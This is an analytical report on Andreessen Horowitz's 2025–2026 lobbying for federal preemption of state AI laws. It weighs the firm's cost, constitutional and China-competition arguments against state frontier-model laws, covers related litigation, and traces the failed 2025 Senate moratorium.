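# Andreessen Horowitz's campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

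## What Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to do

Since early 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has campaigned for federal law to preempt, or override, some state laws on artificial intelligence. It wants Congress to take charge of regulating how companies design, train and release AI models, and to preempt only the state laws that govern those activities.

As a venture capital firm, a16z buys shares in young companies and profits if they grow, so a rule that makes AI models more expensive to build can lower the value of its holdings. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the federal government, the firm called itself "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Open-source developers publish their models for others to download and alter. The firm calls startups and small developers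 "Little Tech". In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from September 2025, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said that many of these companies have no general counsel or policy staff. He also said that because the firm's funds run for ten years, it gains nothing from products that people come to distrust. Lawmakers sometimes assure him that a bill will cover only three or five companies. He answers that a16z wants many companies building the most capable models and rejects the premise that the market will have only five.

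Andreessen Horowitz's campaign followed its opposition to SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Legislators in other states soon introduced their own bills on how developers build models, and the firm turned to Congress.

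### How preemption works

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In *Preemption, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by a16z, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem described three forms of preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that forbids states to pass certain kinds of laws. In conflict preemption, a state law falls because a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or because it undermines the federal law's purpose. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room to legislate. All three forms require a federal law, and Congress had no general statute on AI development when a16z began its campaign, so an express clause was the practical route. Kedem advised Congress to be explicit in any case, since courts presume that states may make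 their own laws.

Perault asked Kedem whether Congress must pass its own transparency rules before it can preempt the states' rules. Kedem said not necessarily and cited Section 230, the 1990s law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That law displaced some state tort and contract claims, though it is not itself a tort or contract law. On that view, Congress can remove a state duty without replacing it, and much of the dispute over a16z's proposals is about whether it should.

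Congress may bar states from passing certain laws, but William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, explained that it may not order them to pass laws or make their officials enforce federal ones. He thought a very broad ban might also invite challenges where it touched subjects that states have long regulated, such as medical practice. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* raised the more practical difficulty that lawmakers would have to agree on a definition of AI, and then on whether to preempt all state AI laws or only those on one layer, such as model development, which a16z chose, or the applications that companies build on top.

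### From the February post to the December roadmap

Andreessen Horowitz set out its position early, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), posted on February 4. Under this proposal, the federal government would be responsible for the "design, construction, and performance of AI models", along with liability for content and intellectual property. States would enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, crime and antitrust, and would continue to set terms for matters such as insurance. Perault also raised the option of a moratorium on state regulation for a set period, an idea from a bipartisan House task force report, but did not ask for one. He wrote that a pause could prevent a lasting "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state laws that apply to the same company. Later that year, in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, he said that the firm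 had supported the moratorium that failed in Congress in July.

In March 2025 a16z sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering ideas for a national AI plan. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarized them for the public in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. (Jai Ramaswamy is the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Collin McCune runs its government affairs.) The three wrote that the federal government "must lead in promoting and regulating a national AI market", while states police harmful conduct within their borders. The word "preempt" does not appear in the summary, but it is hard to see how else Congress could keep the states out of model development. They next recommended that the federal government regulate harms and leave model development alone. Together, the two recommendations mean that only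 Congress should regulate how companies build models, and that it should do so very little.

In April 2025, Axios reported that a16z was fighting proposals to make AI companies disclose more about their models. The firm called compliance "extraordinarily expensive" for startups and argued that the mandates might violate the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has warned that unduly burdensome disclosure rules can chill commercial speech. It proposed instead that developers of base models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, provide a fact sheet called "AI Model Facts." The sheet would include items such as the date a model stopped training. It could also include the model's release date, its terms of service and, once good standards existed, how it performed against them.

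Andreessen Horowitz set out its requests most fully in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025. Four of its nine pillars concern spending and administration: training workers and students, building infrastructure, funding research, and using AI in government services. The other five would punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, set a national transparency standard, and divide authority between Congress and the states.

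The firm's position on that division had moved somewhat toward the states since February. Perault's post would have had Congress regulate the "performance" of models, while the roadmap would have it regulate only their development. Under the post's proposal, states would enforce existing law. Under the roadmap, Congress would also write safe harbors, which are provisions confirming that states can regulate the use of AI and hear tort claims (lawsuits over harm). The fact sheet, however, had become shorter. The December list omits a model's performance against standards, which the firm had suggested in April.

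The order of the pillars is a poor guide to what the firm wants most. The division of authority comes fifth, yet three months earlier McCune had said on a16z's podcast that the coming year's work was "first and foremost some level of federal preemption" and that it would take up most of his team's time. Published documents commit a company to a position, but they are much weaker evidence of what its lobbyists ask for in private, or of which pillars they would trade away to get the fifth. Those private requests matter because of the firm's access to officials. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former White House and congressional aides, reports that top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call McCune at a16z before any other outsider when they weigh moves that could affect tech companies' AI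 plans.

### The line between development and use

The firm's whole plan depends on distinguishing rules about developing AI from rules about using it. Ramaswamy and his coauthors compared AI to the computer, saying that no law dictates how to build one, but the law prohibits using it to hurt someone. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who joined Ramaswamy and Perault in a16z's discussion, compared AI to cars instead. He said California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine for the whole country.

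A ban on using AI for fraud clearly regulates use, because it punishes what a person does with a model, regardless of who built it. On fraud, the firm would leave states more room to legislate than the moratorium would have. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that covers AI along with everything else. In April 2026, in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault said the firm could also accept a fraud statute specifically about AI.

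A ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals is harder to classify. It looks like a consumer protection rule, and the roadmap itself would have providers tell minors that a chatbot is not a licensed professional. But because no human is posing as a professional, the company behind the chatbot can comply only by changing how it answers, perhaps by retraining the model, and that turns a rule about use into a rule about design. Under Perault's February wording, which gave Congress authority over the performance of models, states might have had no say in such a ban. By 2026 he was objecting mainly to the penalties. He said the first draft of a Tennessee bill made it a Class A felony, on a par with first-degree murder, to use an AI system for work that requires a license. He said a prohibition might be right as long as it treated people the same whether or not they used AI.

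Under the firm's scheme, requiring a safety protocol before release counts as regulating development, because the duty arises before anyone has used the model. But a16z does not object to protocols as such. Its roadmap calls on lawmakers to require providers to write protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including how the provider will refuse to help users harm themselves. Providers may well have to train the model to refuse.

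A required audit of a model also counts as regulating development. Perault calls audits and impact assessments "paperwork proposals" that burden startups and do little to prevent a crime like fraud. The same objection would apply if a state required employers to audit the hiring software they use, though that rule would regulate use. Outside child safety, the distinction between punishing harm after it happens and imposing duties beforehand fits the firm's positions better than the one between use and development.

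Tort law also makes the boundary less clear. A state court hearing a negligence claim against a developer may have to judge how the developer built and tested the model, and a large verdict can change how the whole industry works. The roadmap leaves such claims with the states and proposes only that judges consider good-faith safeguards suited to the company's industry and size.

### What would replace the state safety laws

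The main laws at stake are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all apply to large developers of frontier models. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The table compares the laws' main duties with the nearest provisions in the roadmap.

| Duty under state law | Nearest provision in the roadmap |
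|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing severe risks (California, New York) | None for severe risks; protocols for users who mention suicide or self-harm |
| Report serious safety incidents (California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours) | None; antitrust exceptions would let companies share information about misuse of models for cybercrime |
| Undergo annual independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | None; a federal office might test for national security capabilities |
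| Protect whistleblowers (California) | None |
| Publish basic information about a new model (California) | Five facts about each base model, with less powerful models exempt |

If Congress enacted the roadmap as written and it preempted these laws, developers of the most capable models would no longer have to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the government, or undergo outside audits. The whistleblower rules might survive, because states traditionally regulate employment and the roadmap does not define "development".

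The five facts are who built the model; when it was released and what period its training data cover; its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it handles; the languages it supports; and its license or terms of service. Consumers might find these facts useful, but none of them indicates whether the model is dangerous. SB 53 already requires developers to disclose most of them, and it also requires large developers to summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk.

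Federal testing comes closer to the purpose of the state laws. a16z suggests that a technical office could test whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control. But the firm calls this "one option" and does not propose requiring developers to submit models for testing or to act on the results.

The roadmap is much more demanding on minors. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Providers that know a user is between 13 and 17 would have to offer parents usage limits, blackout hours and privacy settings, and tell the user plainly that the system is an AI and not meant for emergencies. These would be real federal duties, but they address a different danger than SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, so they cannot substitute for what those laws require.

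The firm was still using the roadmap as a reference in the spring of 2026, when it cited it in a filing on antitrust guidance (a16z, 2026). A conversation between McCune and Perault that April shows that the firm left out the state-style duties on purpose. McCune said that Democrats in Congress wanted any federal bill to include a safety framework like SB 53's. Perault replied that these were "things we would strongly oppose", because startups would struggle to comply and a few companies would end up controlling the market.

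Perault went slightly beyond the roadmap on testing. He thought it "might be workable" for developers large and small to test their models against a range of benchmarks from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, so that buyers could compare the results. He did not think a rule barring the release of models below a certain score would be workable, because a16z regards such a rule as licensing. He viewed voluntary certification almost the same way if it protected a company from lawsuits, because large companies would find it easier to get certified.

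Other supporters of preemption have been willing to accept more federal regulation in exchange. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law before preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from the same week, combines preemption of certain state laws with reporting duties and mandatory third-party audits for frontier developers.

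## The arguments against a patchwork of state laws

Andreessen Horowitz argues that state regulation of AI development is costly, constitutionally doubtful and hurts the United States in its competition with China. The cost argument matters most because the other two partly depend on it. A court weighing a state law under the Commerce Clause has to consider what the law costs, and a law that costs little cannot slow American companies down much.

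### The cost to small companies

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) repeat the firm's complaint that audits and impact assessments fall hardest on startups, on the grounds that most of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size.

Suppose that complying with one state's AI law costs any company $400,000 a year. A startup with revenue of $4 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, and a company with revenue of $4 billion would spend 0.01%. If a second state passed a similar law with different forms and definitions, adding $200,000, the startup's share would rise to 15%. A single federal law with the same duties would save the startup the $200,000 but not the $400,000. The fixed-cost argument therefore supports light regulation more than it supports federal regulation.

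As evidence, Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. They report that profits fell afterwards by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Their quotation from the study matches the abstract of *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 University of Oxford working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente. Tech Monitor reports declines of 12% and 4.6%, but only for information technology companies. Across all industries, Chen and colleagues found that small companies' profits fell by about one percentage point more than large companies'. They counted any company with fewer than 500 employees as small, which includes many businesses that can afford a lawyer.

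The three economists used data on 698,124 companies with patents in 61 countries. They estimated each company's exposure to the GDPR from the share of output that its industry in its country sold to the European Union in 2010, and checked whether the more exposed companies did worse from 2018 onward. On average, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%, which suggests that compliance costs hurt companies more than lost customers did. The estimate for large technology companies was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no effect on them.

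The effects were much smaller in the journal version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, which appeared in 2024, well over a year before a16z cited the older figures. Frey and Presidente (2024) left European companies out of the main analysis and found no significant average effect on profits. Among the technology companies most exposed to European consumers, profits were 2.1% lower, and the effect faded from 2019. Small companies did worse when the economists measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. They urged caution about this result because their data underrepresent small companies, and they did not necessarily read the link between the GDPR and profits as causal.

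Koski and Valmari found a similar pattern in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, which compared European companies with American ones from 2014 to 2018. Profit margins at Europe's data-intensive companies grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and medium-sized companies fared worst. It is reasonable to believe that the GDPR hurt small technology companies more than large ones, at least for a while.

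It is much less clear that this carries over to state AI laws. The GDPR is one law for the whole European Union, so research on it can measure the cost of demanding regulation but not the extra cost of having many regulators. These studies also do not weigh the benefits. The Oxford economists noted in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* that they had not counted what citizens gain from better data protection. The GDPR also applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' data. Demirer, who worked on a separate study of the GDPR, suggested to MIT Sloan that policymakers consider exemptions based on firm size, which several states have adopted for AI.

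### How many state laws regulate development

Andreessen Horowitz often cites the number of state AI bills. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 in 2025 and over 1,500 more by March 2026. But a bill costs companies little unless it becomes law, and most AI laws do not regulate developers.

In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to figures cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Others set up study bodies or paid for research. Only Colorado imposed significant duties on developers. (Because the figures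 for bills and for laws come from different years, they do not give a rate of passage.)

Even people sympathetic to the firm accept that most state AI bills are narrow. In a16z's discussion of who should regulate AI, Kevin Frazier said that the "vast majority" of about 1,100 bills in 2025 dealt with local concerns that states normally handle. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves write that many state AI laws raise no constitutional problem. The firm objects most to a handful of laws, namely Colorado's 2024 law and the later frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

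### Who has to comply

The three frontier laws apply only above a coverage threshold, a level of training cost, computing power or revenue that few companies reach. A startup below the threshold has nothing to comply with under these laws, which weakens the cost argument. This objection applies less to Colorado's law, SB 24-205, which covered developers that did business in the state and made "high-risk" systems, whatever their models cost to train.

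Perault and Ramaswamy answer that a law can cover more developers than its threshold suggests. The RAISE Act, in the version they examined, applied to any covered model "deployed" in New York, so a developer in another state could be liable because someone else had built a New York service on its model. Open-source developers cannot prevent this, since anyone can download what they publish. New York's legislators had also amended the bill to cover distillation, in which a developer uses an existing model to train its own. As a result, the bill could apply to some companies that never paid for a very large training run.

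But a model that falls below the training-cost threshold stays below it no matter who uses it in New York, so Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the law's reach when they write that "every open source AI model developer would be compelled to comply". Their argument is more convincing as a claim about indirect harm. Many startups build on open models that large developers release. If fear of liability led those developers to keep their models private, startups would lose models they depend on, even though the law imposed no requirements on them. This could happen, but Perault and Ramaswamy cite no developer that has withheld a model for this reason.

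Large developers must follow several state laws at once, which is inconvenient, but obeying one law rarely means breaking another. In most cases a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it must file twice and check two definitions of an incident. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized" and found that the frontier AI bills then before three states were largely similar.

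In a16z's discussion, Ramaswamy replied that training takes months and costs so much that no company could train its models to a different standard in each state. A state that regulates training therefore sets the standard for the whole country. He is probably right about training, but a company can publish a safety framework, report incidents and hire an auditor without making a separate model for each state. Colorado's law came closer to what he fears, because it required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems.

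Frazier objects on democratic grounds that if companies everywhere follow California's rules, people in other states live under laws made by legislators they cannot vote out. That would be true even if compliance were free. It is a good reason to want Congress to decide, but it has no bearing on how strict a federal law should be.

### The constitutional argument

Andreessen Horowitz also believes that courts could strike down some state AI laws even if Congress does nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy begin with the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read it as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law, an implied limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. They therefore argue that states may not fill the gap in federal AI law however they like.

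Under this doctrine, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, impose burdens on interstate commerce that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents, or control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Few AI laws discriminate, so Perault and Ramaswamy concentrate on the other two limits. It is unsettled whether control over out-of-state commerce is still enough by itself to invalidate a law. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales made in other states, but some commentators now treat such control as one of the burdens to be weighed.

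Courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce using Pike balancing, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. A law fails if that burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. Courts have traditionally used the test against rules that obstruct transport, such as state requirements that trucks passing through carry particular safety equipment.

The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows how hard the test is to meet. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states. Opponents put the added cost at 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total, but their challenge failed. The lead opinion stressed that farmers could change all their operations, set some aside for California or stop selling there, and that they could pass some of the cost on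 to customers.

Three justices would have abandoned Pike balancing, but six wanted to keep it. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, took the burden more seriously. Roberts would have sent the case back to a lower court to consider the balancing, although Perault and Ramaswamy write that these four would have invalidated the law.

Perault and Ramaswamy draw five factors from this case law: excessive costs, reach into other states, non-financial harms, disruption to the flow of commerce, and whether companies can avoid the burden. They apply these factors to several state proposals, including the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, which was amended before the governor signed it.

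They say the act would make developers pay for protocols, testing and disclosure that do little for New Yorkers' safety, but they estimate neither the cost nor the benefit. They also claim that no provision of the act strengthens protection against harmful AI. Yet they quote its requirement that developers adopt "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they warn that the act could block the release of a model that poses such a risk.

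The act could indeed cover a company that trained its model in Washington State and never dealt with anyone in New York, and training costs count toward the threshold wherever the company incurs them. But California's pork law also reached farms in other states. The two also describe nonfinancial harms, saying that a small company might neglect everyday safety problems while it writes reports on catastrophic ones, and that disclosure rules compel companies to speak. They say little about how the act would disrupt the flow of commerce the way a rule on trucks or trains does.

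Their best argument is that an open-source developer cannot avoid the burden by keeping its model out of New York, whereas a pork producer can stop selling in California. If the developer gives the model away, it has no price to raise, and it cannot write a safety protocol that covers only New York. Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a judge might see giving products away as merely a favored way of doing business, which the Court declined to protect in *Ross*. The argument is much weaker for a company that sells access to a closed model, because it can turn away New York customers, though imperfectly, and charge its other customers more.

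By April 2026 the firm was less confident that courts could settle the matter. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". They said that court decisions don't establish whether a law is clearly excessive when it costs $2 for every $1 of benefit, or only when it costs $3 or $4. They proposed that legislatures estimate the costs and benefits of AI bills before passing them, that the federal office that reviews regulations analyze state laws, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously. The company reports would be useful, although companies that dislike a law would have a reason to exaggerate. For now the lack of data probably helps the states, because a challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

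### The cases so far

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the courts a chance to apply the doctrine on April 9, 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205. Andreessen Horowitz is not a party. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins with free speech, claiming that the law would force xAI to change what its model Grok says. It also alleges that the law regulates conduct entirely outside Colorado and fails Pike balancing, since it applies wherever an AI system affects a single Colorado resident. xAI has no offices in the state, but it acknowledges that it has customers and many registered users there.

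The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The parties then jointly asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might change the law, and a magistrate judge agreed in late April. Under the order, xAI would renew its challenge within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules or a new law, HR Dive (2026) reports. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Colorado has since replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26. No ruling on the Commerce Clause claims has been reported.

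xAI has also failed, so far, to block laws in two other states, but these cases say little about the dormant Commerce Clause. In California, a district court refused to suspend a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Minnesota, a federal judge declined in September 2026 to suspend a ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people. That suit rests on the First Amendment, and the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

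### Competition with China

a16z wrote that China and other competitors were "moving fast to standardize and scale" while American developers faced conflicting state laws. It added that China was helping new companies emerge while American states made it harder for startups to compete.

Supporters of this argument often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released the open model R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models on several tests, and Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". If the American lead is small, even a short delay could matter. If American companies published fewer open models, developers around the world might build on Chinese ones instead.

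But DeepSeek succeeded in China, which in important respects regulates AI more strictly than any American state does. Since 2023, China has required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government, and it controls the political content of their models' output.

A supporter of preemption could answer that China's rules are at least national, which is a fair argument for uniform rules but not a reason to make them light. How much the United States would lose by leaving AI regulation to the states depends on how much state laws slow its developers, and there is little evidence on that.

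### When Congress has preempted state technology laws

Congress has faced similar choices about aircraft, cars, food and nuclear power. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that it has usually preempted state laws on new technologies to keep them from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its rules on the rest, or to use federal expertise.

Vehicle emissions rules are an example of fragmentation. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that other states had no need to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the carmakers asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California seek a waiver, and the industry adapted to two standards.

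Congress can override a single state's law, as it did after Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. About half the states had similar proposals pending, so the industry had reason to expect Vermont's rule to spread.

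In both cases Congress replaced the state rules with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins say this is typical. They also say the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private companies or people. If they are right, a bare ban on state AI laws would be legally risky. Allon Kedem, the lawyer on a16z's panel, took a more permissive view. Congress can also set national rules and leave states free to enforce them, as it did in its law on nutrition labels.

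In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought it was too early for Congress to broadly preempt state AI laws. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, which is a national industry, and suggested starting with national security risks and transparency. The best time to act, in their view, is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. That time is closer now than when they wrote, because three states have frontier AI laws and Illinois requires audits that the other two do not.

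The argument for waiting is that states can try different rules at once and Congress can learn from the results. Colorado's experience partly supports this. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas narrowed its own before passing it, and Colorado replaced its law without enforcing it, though the lawsuit may have hastened the change. But nobody learned how the original law would have affected companies or consumers. Experiments with rules on model development are also hard to interpret, because if every large developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

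Ramaswamy and Perault nevertheless recommend such experiments, in which states would "test alternative regulatory designs in parallel" and give judges better evidence. Under the preemption that a16z wants, states could run these experiments on how AI is used but not on how it is developed, where the firm says the costs are highest.

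## The 2025 moratorium and the later federal attempts

Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when it considered a ban broader than a16z's own proposal. That May the House passed President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote. It included a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" in interstate commerce, with a few exceptions (quoted in Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025).

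The exception for generally applicable laws would still have let a state prosecute someone who committed fraud with a chatbot, but the state could not have enforced a law written specifically against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI.

### How the Senate changed the moratorium

Republicans chose a budget reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition on federal money. States would have had to observe it to get a share of $500 million in new grants for extending broadband to underserved areas.

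The new grants were small, but the program behind them already had $42.5 billion to distribute. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a state that accepted any of the new money would also have put its share of the $42.5 billion at risk. An earlier wording might have threatened that share even if the state declined the new grants. The drafters narrowed the provision after the Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd Rule, approved it and then reopened her decision.

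This design suited the firm's purposes poorly. Montana's share of the broadband program equals 22% of its state budget, while New York's equals only 0.3%, so the condition would have put the most pressure on rural states that do little to regulate AI. New York could have refused the new grants at little cost and kept its AI laws, which a16z objected to far more than Montana's.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the provision because her state protects musicians from unauthorized AI imitations. A compromise between her and Cruz, reported on June 30, cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. Exempted laws still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", and the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expected much litigation over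 that phrase. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The deal lasted less than a day. By that evening Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to strike the moratorium, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). At about 4:30 the next morning, July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

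That margin overstates the opposition. Only Tillis voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters expected to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Before the vote, six Republican senators had voiced opposition or doubts: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Kevin Cramer, Rick Scott and Ron Johnson. Together with a united Democratic caucus, all six would have formed a small majority.

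But opposition outside the Senate was broad. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. In the House, the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the budget bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

### How far the moratorium matched the firm's position

Andreessen Horowitz had said that states should police harmful uses of AI, and the moratorium would have blocked many laws that do so. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 state laws it would have stopped. They ranged from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The attorneys general also pointed to laws against automated phone scams and rent-setting algorithms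 that discriminate.

Bullock shows how unusual this breadth was by comparing it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That act also preempted state laws while reducing federal regulation, but only laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States continued to license pilots and zone airports, whereas an equivalent of the AI moratorium would have blocked every state law about airplanes.

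On a16z's podcast in April 2026, Perault acknowledged that the firm's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium". His colleague Collin McCune was more defensive, saying it was "simply not true" that Congress had tried to make any state AI legislation illegal. McCune is right that states would have kept their general laws, but the moratorium covered almost all laws written specifically for AI, which were the ones people feared losing.

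The firm therefore backed a measure that went well beyond its stated principle. It may have judged that a broad, temporary ban was better than none. That would fit McCune's later description of the moratorium as a "temporary reprieve" that would not have solved the whole problem.

### The firm's part in the moratorium

a16z almost certainly wanted the moratorium to pass. Perault said so in September 2025, and Fortune (2025) had reported it the month before. During the Senate debate, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for the firm and for Meta. It also reported that Marc Andreessen had shared posts supporting the provision on June 25. His posts are evidence of a founder's opinion but not of what the firm's lobbyists did.

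In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network, which lists a16z as a partner, also urged senators of both parties to support Cruz's version and promised to mobilize advocates in all 50 states. a16z shared the campaign with the network's other partners, which include the startup investor Y Combinator and Scale AI.

Lobbying disclosures do not show how much Andreessen Horowitz spent on the moratorium, because the totals cover digital assets and other subjects along with AI. The firm spent nearly $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $950,000 in an earlier year, according to Punchbowl News. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, puts its total for 2023 through 2025 at $6.24 million.

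The claim that the idea came from a16z rests mainly on an unnamed lobbyist, who told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that originated with the firm rather than the largest technology companies. The lobbyist said those companies also wanted a ban but feared looking greedy, while the "less experienced" a16z simply asked for one. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents also described the firm as aggressive, but told Obsolete that the provision began as a coordinated effort by several technology companies.

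Other evidence suggests that the idea of a moratorium did not start with the firm. Obsolete traces it to a May 2024 post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In early 2025 the trade group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Andreessen Horowitz's submission to the White House asked for a law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development", much narrower than what the House passed. In Congress, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky was the first to propose the provision, according to IAPP.

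The evidence suggests that a16z was among the moratorium's most determined backers, but it does not establish that the firm came up with the idea or wrote the text.

### The argument over a pause with no federal law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known objection from within the industry. In The New York Times, he sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that it would leave states unable to act, with no national policy as a backstop.

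The moratorium's supporters replied that the alternative was worse. Microsoft's Fred Humphries warned of 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the moratorium the "correct small government position" and said that moderate federal regulation would help the United States win the AI race. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that a years-long rulemaking process could fall behind the technology.

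None of this answers Amodei's point, because the bill did not create the federal regulation that Sacks described. Representative Jay Obernolte, who championed the moratorium in the House, had said that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Claims that state laws conflict were also imprecise. When Obsolete asked for examples of state laws with incompatible requirements, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, cited 57 different definitions of AI but gave no example of a company that would have to break one law to obey another.

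Bullock makes a better argument for preemption than its supporters did. He argues that early rules can become entrenched before anyone understands the technology, so there is a case for preempting them before they spread. But he rejects a ten-year moratorium because lawmakers cannot predict which problems will be local. If Congress had imposed a similar ban in the early days of electricity, he writes, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians.

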